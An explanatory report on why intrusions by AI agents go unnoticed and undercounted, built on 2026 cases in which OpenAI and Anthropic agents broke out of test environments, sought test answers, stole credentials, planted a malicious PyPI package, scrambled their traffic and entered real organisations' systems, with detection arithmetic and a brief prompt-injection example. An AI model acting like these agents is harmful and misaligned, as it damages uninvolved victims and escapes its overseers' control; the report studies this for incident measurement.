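# Undetected AI intrusions and what they do to AI incident counts

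## What has to happen before an AI intrusion is counted?

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began notifying three organisations that its Claude models had broken into their computer systems during security tests. By the time it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

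Those intrusions are on the public record because Anthropic searched its own files and published what it found. Public lists of AI incidents consist mostly of news stories, so they miss intrusions that nobody finds. People still use these lists to judge how dangerous AI systems are and whether the danger is growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, builds an index of incidents partly from such a list. How far the lists fall short of the real number therefore matters in practice, but it is hard to establish because nobody can inspect the missing cases.

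### The basic terms

An *intrusion* is access to a computer system without its owner's permission. Even signing in with a guessed password counts. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes attempts to gain access in its definition. The narrower definition works better for counting because attempts would far outnumber successful intrusions. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application.

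An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions on computers, with little or no human direction between steps. For example, a model is working as an agent when it scans a network, tries passwords, reads the files it finds and uses their contents to decide what to do next, but not when it drafts a fraudulent email for someone as a chatbot. An *AI-agent intrusion* is an intrusion in which an agent did a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person directed it to attack. Careful people will sometimes disagree about what counts as substantial.

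Most of what anyone can learn about an intrusion afterwards comes from *logs*. NIST defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's systems and networks, such as a user signing in or a program opening a file. Logs are too long for people to read through, so organisations use software to search them for suspicious patterns. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls such a pattern an attack signature, a specific sequence of events that points to an attempt at unauthorised access. When the software finds a match, it raises an *alert*, a message that something needs checking. An intrusion can leave many log entries without setting off an alert, or it can set off an alert that a busy analyst closes.

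Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures *dwell time* as the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. An intrusion that nobody discovers has no dwell time to record, so it cannot raise the average.

An *incident database* is a public collection of reported AI incidents, usually built from news stories and published reports. One, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks by mid-November 2026, with the warning that its counts "show what got noticed and written up".

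### Attackers who use AI, and agents that stray

The term "AI-agent intrusion" covers two kinds of event, which differ in whether a person chose the real target. In the first, a person directs an agent to attack a victim. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a cyber-espionage campaign of this kind, in which people directed and oversaw Claude while the model carried out most of the operations by itself. In the second, an agent ends up inside a real system while working on some other task. The Anthropic models had been told to attack made-up companies in a hacking exercise, but a misconfigured test environment left the real internet within reach. They ended up inside the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

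Some cases are still hard to classify. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how security testers used an email to pass malicious instructions to Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent, which let them extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The agent belonged to the user and normally did harmless work. But a person chose the target, so the same attack by criminals would be classed with the attacks that people direct.

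The distinction matters for counting because the evidence ends up in different places. Attackers want to stay hidden, but those who want a ransom eventually have to tell the victim. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of the firm's 2025 investigations. A stray agent has no reason to demand a ransom, but the company running it may well hold a transcript of everything it did, which will show whether it broke in if somebody reads it. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines leaves no such transcript with any developer.

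### Four steps from event to record

For an AI-agent intrusion to be counted, someone has to notice it, someone has to trace it to AI, someone has to make it public, and a database has to include it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same path for AI incidents in general, as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. "Recording" means that a record of the harm is created and survives. For an intrusion, this depends largely on logs, and it affects both noticing and tracing. The last two filters, whether a database picks up the report and whether the report fits the database's definitions, correspond to the fourth step above.

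In *victim detection*, the owner of a system finds the intrusion by its own means. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had detected and contained an AI agent inside its infrastructure. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), recounts the case. In *outside notification*, the owner learns of the intrusion from someone else, who may be the AI developer. Developers can miss intrusions too, and Anthropic later reported that its first search had overlooked a fourth one, from January 2026. A third party may also be the first to report an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)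 mentions this episode.

The next step is *attribution to AI*, which means establishing that an AI agent carried out the intrusion and, if possible, identifying the model. The difficulty depends heavily on who noticed the intrusion. A developer who finds it in a model's transcripts already has the attribution. A victim has at most a record of a sign-in and a string of commands, which could have come from a person, an ordinary script or an agent. Even that record may be gone, because some intrusions last much longer than 90 days, which Mandiant describes as the standard period for keeping logs. Without the record, the case may still be counted as an intrusion, but not as an AI intrusion.

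Whoever knows about the intrusion then has to publish it or tell someone who will. A legal duty to report does not guarantee this. California's frontier AI law and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a handful of developers to report certain security breaches and loss-of-control events, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither law requires public disclosure. A regulator could therefore have a full account of an intrusion that never appears in any incident database.

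After an intrusion is made public, it still has to be entered in an incident database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risk, notes that these databases rely on media coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. An intrusion by a little-known firm's agent, reported in Korean on the firm's own site, is less likely to be entered than one by Claude. The definition of an incident can also exclude cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* defines an incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm, so an intrusion in which the agent got in, looked around and left might not qualify.

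The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. Anthropic treated four test runs against the same organisation as a single incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose AI monitor collects news reports, has one entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), that covers several intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Anyone comparing a count with the true number has to use the same unit for both. One intrusion per victim organisation per episode is a reasonable choice.

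### The arithmetic

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases along the funnel "compound multiplicatively", and the expected count follows from that directly. Let N be the true number of AI-agent intrusions in some period. Then

expected count = N × d × a × p × r

where d is the share of intrusions that someone notices, a the share of noticed intrusions that someone traces to AI, p the share of traced intrusions that become public, and r the share of public ones that the database records.

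Each share is a fraction of the intrusions that passed the previous step, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent. Noisy intrusions, for example, can be both easier to notice and easier to trace. But each share must be measured on the right group. The fraction of all data breaches that companies disclose cannot be used as p without some argument that companies disclose AI-traced intrusions at the same rate.

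Here is an example. All the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and none of them is an estimate.

| Step | Share surviving (invented) | Intrusions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI-agent intrusions | | 200 |
| Someone notices | 50% | 100 |
| Someone traces it to AI | 40% | 40 |
| Someone makes it public | 50% | 20 |
| The database records it | 80% | 16 |

The *recording share* is the fraction of real incidents that end up in the database, here 16 out of 200, or 8%. The *undercount multiplier* is one divided by the recording share, here 12.5. Multiplying the 16 recorded incidents by 12.5 gives the original 200. No single step in the table looks disastrous, but together the steps leave out 92% of the intrusions.

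Multiplying the shares also compounds the uncertainty in each one. Suppose an analyst uses the table's values for the four shares, but each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which would be a small error for quantities this hard to observe. If all four errors go in the same direction, with each share capped at 100%, the multiplier could be as low as 3 or as high as 63. The same 16 records could then represent about 50 intrusions or about 1,000.

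Chance adds more uncertainty, since 16 is only the average count. If each of the 200 intrusions had an independent 8% chance of reaching the database, the count would usually be between 9 and 23, and multiplying by 12.5 would give estimates from about 110 to about 290. Real cases are more clustered than that. A single search of Anthropic's transcripts added three intrusions to the record at once, and none of them would have been added if the company had not searched.

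A single overall tracing rate can also hide differences that depend on who noticed the intrusion. Of the 100 noticed intrusions in the table, suppose that AI developers found 20 and traced every one, while victims and other outsiders found 80 and traced only 20. The overall rate is still 40%. If traced cases from both groups are equally likely to get through the remaining steps, each group supplies 8 of the 16 records. Developers would then have found half the cases in the database, but only 20 of the 200 intrusions that took place. Someone reading the entries would get a badly wrong idea of what a typical AI intrusion looks like and who tends to catch it.

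### Entries that should not be there

The factors described so far lower the count, but false and exaggerated reports raise it. An attacker may boast of using AI, a victim may blame AI for an ordinary break-in, or a database may list one event twice. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 33 of its 289 entries "suspected" because they rest on thin evidence, a single secondary source or an attacker's own claim, though some of them are presumably real.

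Duplicates can distort incident counts more than false claims do. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a late follow-up story can appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots mishandling conversations about self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend pieces, three individual cases remained. Self-harm is a different subject from intrusions and attracts a lot of commentary, but a widely reported hack would produce duplicates in the same way.

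Recording an incident can also exaggerate it. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD entry, both companies' agents escaped controlled environments and evaded containment. Anthropic says its own models went through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. Company reports on misuse have a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that they mix harms that may have occurred with harms the company prevented, for example by banning accounts.

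The database total is N × d × a × p × r + F, where F is the number of entries that do not belong. These false entries have to be removed before the multiplier is applied, or they will be scaled up too. If the database in the example held 4 false entries as well as its 16 good ones, scaling up all 20 would give an estimate of 250 intrusions when there were 200.

The total can therefore be too high or too low, though too low is more likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suspects that underreporting "heavily dominates" in the news-based database it uses, and Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database which overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Both judgements are about AI incidents in general. They would be wrong wherever the total exceeded the true number. By the formula, that happens only if the false fraction of the entries is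 larger than one minus the recording share. At a recording share of 8%, more than 92% of the entries would have to be false. For a kind of intrusion so spectacular that 90% of cases reached the database, more than 10% would have to be false.

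## Who noticed the AI intrusions of 2026?

Usually, nobody can check how often intrusions go unnoticed. In several cases from 2026, AI developers' own agents strayed into real systems during testing or training. These cases are easier to study because the developers kept transcripts of what the agents did. OpenAI, Anthropic and some of the victims have also published dates, so in most cases it is possible to work out who noticed first, how long that took and who told the victim. The cases are a poor guide to attacks that people direct, because no person chose the real targets.

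### Hugging Face caught the agents itself

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to stay in a sealed environment, but they got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a server that fetched software packages for the test machines. They then looked for the test answers, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face.

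A technical report OpenAI published in August describes what happened next. The agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July one agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and when Hugging Face's servers processed it, they exposed some of the company's own credentials. Later that day the agents were running their own commands on those servers. They went from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

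Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent the first two days of that period getting out of OpenAI's environment and setting up a base on someone else's machine. They were then inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, from Saturday to Monday. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

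Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems through its own monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The monitoring uses a language model to separate real threats from noise in security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. By the time it published the disclosure, Hugging Face had also worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model the agent ran on or whose it was.

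Hugging Face did not act on the first signs, however. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the July reconstruction, reports that several layers of the security software produced signals during the attack, but the software did not connect them or raise their severity as it should have. This does not show that a member of staff saw an urgent warning and ignored it.

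As one of its repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, so slow weekend cover plausibly explains part of the delay, though the company does not say this in its disclosure.

The two accounts partly conflict, since Hugging Face credits the discovery to the correlation of signals and noze says that correlation was missing. They can both be true if the monitoring correlated the signals late. Either way, Hugging Face shut the agents out without outside help.

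Even after noticing an intrusion, a victim can badly underestimate it. Hugging Face's own logs did not cover the whole attack. While stopping it, staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as their base, and much of the reconstruction relies on those. The agents had also scrambled their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that analysts recovered after reproducing the encryption key.

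### OpenAI's alarms pointed at its own servers

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the break-in. The company missed some of them and failed to act on others, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports. The technical report gives the sequence:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on the package server, and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.
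- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was sweeping the research network for open ports, the numbered channels through which computers accept connections. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the package server out, another alert led staff to an administrator-level compromise of that server. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

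Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different route.

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production servers. During the intrusion, OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside another company. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk the company gave at a security conference to date it to 16 July.

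A third alert, on 19 July, led to the answer. It was again about activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff traced it to an outside account where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced the next day that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI did.

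The agents also entered systems belonging to two other victims that week. The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents got into it with a credential that had leaked earlier. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and launched their attack from there. Modal's own platform was not compromised. Both are intrusions under the definition used here. Investigators at Hugging Face and OpenAI found them while tracing the larger attack, and neither seems likely to have reached the news by itself. A database with a single entry for "the Hugging Face hack" would leave out two of the three victims.

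OpenAI also found earlier trespasses on Hugging Face's platform. In May, agents in other research runs used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The agents used six of these tokens to create a repository, and one agent then set up a small relay for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack. Hugging Face's detection of the July attack is the best-documented case of a victim noticing an intrusion in 2026, but the company may have missed these quieter intrusions in May.

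For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to understand how the models had behaved in this incident. The investigation was an outside review of a known case, not an independent search for other victims.

### Anthropic searched its transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July its staff stopped all cybersecurity tests and started going through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents across six runs, and on 27 July they notified the three organisations.

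Four of the runs hit the same company, whose web address happened to match the name of a made-up target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, an internal research model failed to reach its made-up target, searched the internet for alternatives and broke into a company's web application. The model stopped after identifying the company as real.

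The remaining incident is the hardest to classify by who noticed. Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its fictional scenario for employees to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

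So an outside system caught part of this attack within the hour, months before most people had heard of such incidents. PyPI caught a malicious package, but there is no indication that it knew an AI had made the package or that someone was using stolen credentials inside the security company. Anthropic later gave the PyPI team the technical details. In terms of the earlier formula, someone noticed the upload but did not trace it to AI. The intrusion that followed is a separate event, which the registry could not see.

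Anthropic treats this as one incident with one victim organisation, although the code ran on 14 other systems. Some of those may have been other scanners, which run suspicious code on purpose, and several may have belonged to the same owner. Counting every system where the code ran would still give a very different total.

Anthropic's evidence that the victims had not noticed the intrusions covers only the two organisations it had reached by 30 July. Near the end of its post, Anthropic writes more broadly that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but it could not yet have known this about an organisation it had not spoken to. It also does not identify the two that replied, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the security company, which ought to be better than most at spotting an intruder.

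The earliest of these incidents date from April, so between 88 and 117 days passed before Anthropic sent the notices for them. Most of that time passed before the company started looking. Once it did, it needed about a day to find all three incidents and three more days to notify the victims. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

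This search missed the fourth intrusion, which dated from January 2026, and the company did not find it for about six months or more. A review in September covered 481 million transcripts, around 3,400 times as many as the first. Despite that miss, searching transcripts is a much better way to find stray agents than waiting for victims to complain.

### The Medicare portal and a late email

OpenAI also carried out a retrospective review and found a case where the victim was a government. In June, one of its agents was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that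 the government released in November.

The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through its public interface, without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The portal was one of four Australian government systems the agent reached, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles press reports on the case.

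The access took place on 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to discover the access and at least 29 more to report it, which left the agency without a warning for 84 days. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier.

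OpenAI sent the notice to the agency's inbox for security reports from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They started to check the claim after the weekend and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The agency has a security operations centre that runs day and night, but in the released documents the centre's involvement starts after the email, and nothing in that timeline suggests that it had noticed the agent in June.

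Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes a review of archived copies of the website, which found that the site's own code directed visitors to an access point that required no login. The agent may simply have gone where the code directed it. At that time, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

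Three days later, OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". This is enough to make the incident an intrusion in the sense used here. The doubts still matter for detection, because if the agent was partly following a path that the site itself offered, that part of its activity would have looked much like ordinary use.

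### Outsiders found traces in public records

Researchers who were neither victims nor developers found the next set of cases. Led by Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, they looked at records from urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web page on a user's behalf and reports what it finds. Agents with restricted internet access had been using it as a go-between. The researchers' paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

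These included three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico on 25 and 26 May, a site called Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The agent in the Medicare case had failed to get the Institute's data, which is separate from the Medicare portal. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. They also found signs that agents were active by 6 March, at least two months before the previously reported incidents.

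A week later the team published a second set of findings, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which also drew on a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. They describe failed hacking attempts against a US Department of Education site and against Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also probed sites of the White House, several federal departments and a number of states, sometimes breaking the sites' rules. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining information that was not already public. On this evidence, the events were attempts and do not belong in a count of intrusions.

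On 17 June AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the US Education Department's site while looking for school statistics, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The requests included a basic SQL injection, which puts database commands into a field meant for ordinary input. Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department then said that a review had found no evidence of an effect on its services. It is unclear whether anyone there had noticed the traffic in June. Outside researchers noticed the attempts and traced them to AI, but they were not confident that the developer was OpenAI.

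OpenAI made its own disclosure at about the same time, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) names the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department as targets. Transluce's findings would not support the word "infiltrated", but OpenAI has access to its agents' own records and may have seen things that never passed through the two public services. It is too early to count these events as confirmed intrusions or to rule them out.

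Transluce's method only works for agents that connect to their targets through a service with public records. An agent that connects directly leaves nothing in those records for outsiders to find.

The UK AI Security Institute, which reported Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, was also neither the victim nor the developer. But it was running the test, so it did not have to reconstruct the activity from scattered traces.

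### Which cases can show how often victims notice?

The Hugging Face intrusion became public because the victim noticed it. Such cases cannot show how often victims notice intrusions, because the ones they miss do not become public this way. If victims had reported every known intrusion, the apparent detection rate would be 100%, whatever the true rate was.

To measure how often victims notice AI intrusions, someone has to find the intrusions without relying on the victims, then ask the victims what they knew. A developer can find intrusions by searching its transcripts. This method has produced answers for three organisations so far. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Services Australia apparently had not either.

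There is a good case for adding Hugging Face as a fourth. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from its own network, and the investigation found Hugging Face's credentials within a day, so OpenAI would probably have found that intrusion even if Hugging Face had said nothing. Leaving it out would make victims look worse at noticing intrusions than they are, since it would exclude the only known case in which the victim noticed. One in four is a fairer summary than none in three, although four cases are far too few to establish a rate.

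The searches that found these four were also narrow. They covered only the developers' own tests and training, so they provide little evidence about agents that customers run and none about a model that an attacker has downloaded.

The developers' searches were also linked. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing earlier activity after the same event. Much of what is known about stray agents in 2026 therefore goes back to one company whose monitoring worked. Without that monitoring, OpenAI's alert of 19 July might have led to the same disclosure and reviews a little later, but it might also have stayed internal, as the alerts of 27 June and 5 July had. The intrusions that came to light from July onwards had happened as early as January, and there could easily be others from the same months where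 nobody has searched.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour by late August. This larger figure includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Many such incidents need not involve anyone else's computer, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

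The table below lists the cases by who noticed first. For cases found by developers' searches, the delay is counted up to the date the developer found or had documented the intrusion; the victims learned of it later.

| Case | First to notice | Time until noticed | Who told the victim | Had the victim noticed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Found by the victim** | | | | |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July (OpenAI's agents) | Hugging Face's monitoring | About two and a half days at most | Nobody; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Yes |
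| **Found by following that attack** | | | | |
| Organization 1 user and Modal customer, from 9 July (OpenAI's agents) | Investigators at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Up to 11 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Found by a developer's search** | | | | |
| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic's agents) | Anthropic; PyPI had removed the malicious package without seeing the intrusion | Up to 16 weeks | Anthropic, notices sent 27 July | No, for the two reached; third not reached by 30 July |
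| Fourth Anthropic case, January | Anthropic | About six months or more | Unclear | Unclear |
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June (OpenAI's agent) | OpenAI | Up to 55 days | OpenAI, 10 September | No sign that it had |
| **Found by outsiders or testers** | | | | |
| US Education Department, 17 June (failed attempt) | Transluce | Up to 100 days | Transluce, 25 September | Unclear |
| University of New Mexico, Data USA and Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, May–June (attempts) | Transluce | Three to four months, to publication | Unclear | Unclear |
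| UK AI Security Institute test runs (unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5) | The institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

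## Why do victims fail to notice?

As far as the published accounts show, nothing stopped working or went missing at Services Australia or at the two companies that Anthropic reached. Copying data leaves the original in place, and reading the rows in the database that Claude Opus 4.7 got into would not have removed any of them.

Mandiant found that attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases. Stray agents and spies send no such message, so the owner has to spot the activity in the logs or in an alert.

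### Hostile activity looks ordinary

According to Anthropic, its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and access points that required no login. One model read credentials from a debugging page that a company had left open to the internet. Once an intruder has a valid password, its sign-in looks much like an employee's.

That problem is much older than AI agents. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility with more than 17,000 users. In the team's reports on 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022, attackers most often got in with the credentials of an existing account.

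The centre's 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 give an idea of how much hostile traffic an ordinary network receives. Over 578 days, its automatic blocking system stopped attempts from 721,169 internet addresses. About 97% of the resulting alerts were for scanning, in which someone checks many machines for a way in. When Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, most would have had little reason to treat the scan as unusual. Even the security team could not always recognise its own activity. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a team member had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

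Companies' own AI agents now make intrusions harder to notice. Coding agents open command shells, read stored credentials and create network tunnels as part of their normal work. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this activity looks the same to detection software as the early stages of an intrusion. It presents a security vendor's review of about 16.9 million alerts, of which about 73,000 involved AI tools. The vendor classed 94.1% of those 73,000 as noise and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose almost eightfold between February and June 2026.

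These figures are not a count of AI-agent intrusions. If the vendor mistook an intruding agent for a developer's coding assistant, the alert would be among the 94.1%.

### A good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them hostile. Its detection software flags 99% of hostile events and only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags about ten hostile events and about 1,000 harmless ones. The security team therefore receives about 1,010 alerts, and about 1% of them are real.

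In general, if h is the fraction of events that are hostile, t the fraction of hostile events the software flags and f the fraction of harmless events it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = (h × t) / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is 0.00001, so the false-alarm rate f dominates the result. Improving t from 99% to a perfect 100% would add one real alert every ten days. Reducing f helps much more:

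| Harmless events flagged | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Statisticians call the mistake of ignoring how rare intrusions are the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the idea to a small site with a million log records a day, two daily intrusions that leave ten records each, and one security officer who probably has other duties. Even if the software flagged every intrusion record, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. For two thirds of them to be real, the software could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records.

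Axelsson expected people to give up on a detector long before only 2% of its alarms were real. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. No one had yet run such experiments in computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes one that Dutt and colleagues ran in 2012. Some participants trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were real threats, and others on a set of which only 12% were. When both groups then judged a new set, those who had trained on the 12% set caught fewer of the real threats and raised more false alarms. Seeing fewer real attacks therefore seems to make people worse at recognising them, and real attacks make up far less than 12% of the alarms that a working security team sees.

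### Overloaded security teams

At NCSA, only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts (about 0.01%) in the later part of the data came from successful attacks. Failed attacks accounted for 27%. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched something that had an acceptable explanation, such as outdated software the organisation had decided to keep. Yang and colleagues could not explain the remaining 24% and say some may have come from attacks the team missed.

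The blocking system dealt with 45% of the alerts by itself, which still left 13,764 a day for a team of nine. Even if all nine worked every day and did nothing else, each would have to review about 1,500 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds of an eight-hour shift. In practice, staff look at alerts in groups and ignore whole categories, which can easily include alerts about real intrusions.

A single break-in, in November 2021, set off 1,101 of the 1,114 real alerts, so all the other successful attacks in that period can have produced only about a dozen between them. At 3:42 in the morning, the attacker found a database account with no password, which raised no alert. Two minutes later the attacker began using the machine to scan others, which raised many alerts, and an analyst cut the machine off at 7:11. Yang and colleagues note that the team might well have missed the intrusion if the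 attacker had done nothing after getting in.

Between 2018 and 2022, the team investigated 11 successful attacks, including four that the network alerts could not have revealed. These 11 exclude any attacks the team never discovered, so seven in eleven is not the team's detection rate.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a similar workload, based on a survey of 20 security staff and interviews with 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. The interviews suggest that most of these alarms are benign triggers, meaning that harmless activity matched a detection rule and the software was usually working as it should. One interviewee had a customer that sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command, so every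 sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The team could not switch the rule off because they needed it to catch real attacks.

Other measurements are lower. SC Media reports that Arctic Wolf, a security firm, found that 71% of the alerts its customers received between May 2024 and April 2025 were false. The percentage depends on what a firm counts as false and how much it filters before an alert reaches anyone, so Arctic Wolf's figure is hard to compare with NCSA's. The base-rate limit that Axelsson described is still a primary cause of alert fatigue, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field.

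Overload can lead directly to a missed attack when someone sees a real alert and dismisses it. In 2013, new software at the American retailer Target detected malware on the company's network. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action, and the attackers stole customers' card data. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 members of a security team which real alarms from their own workplace pointed to a real problem. The staff answered correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. That is a good score for difficult judgements, but they knew that researchers were watching and did not have thousands of other alarms waiting.

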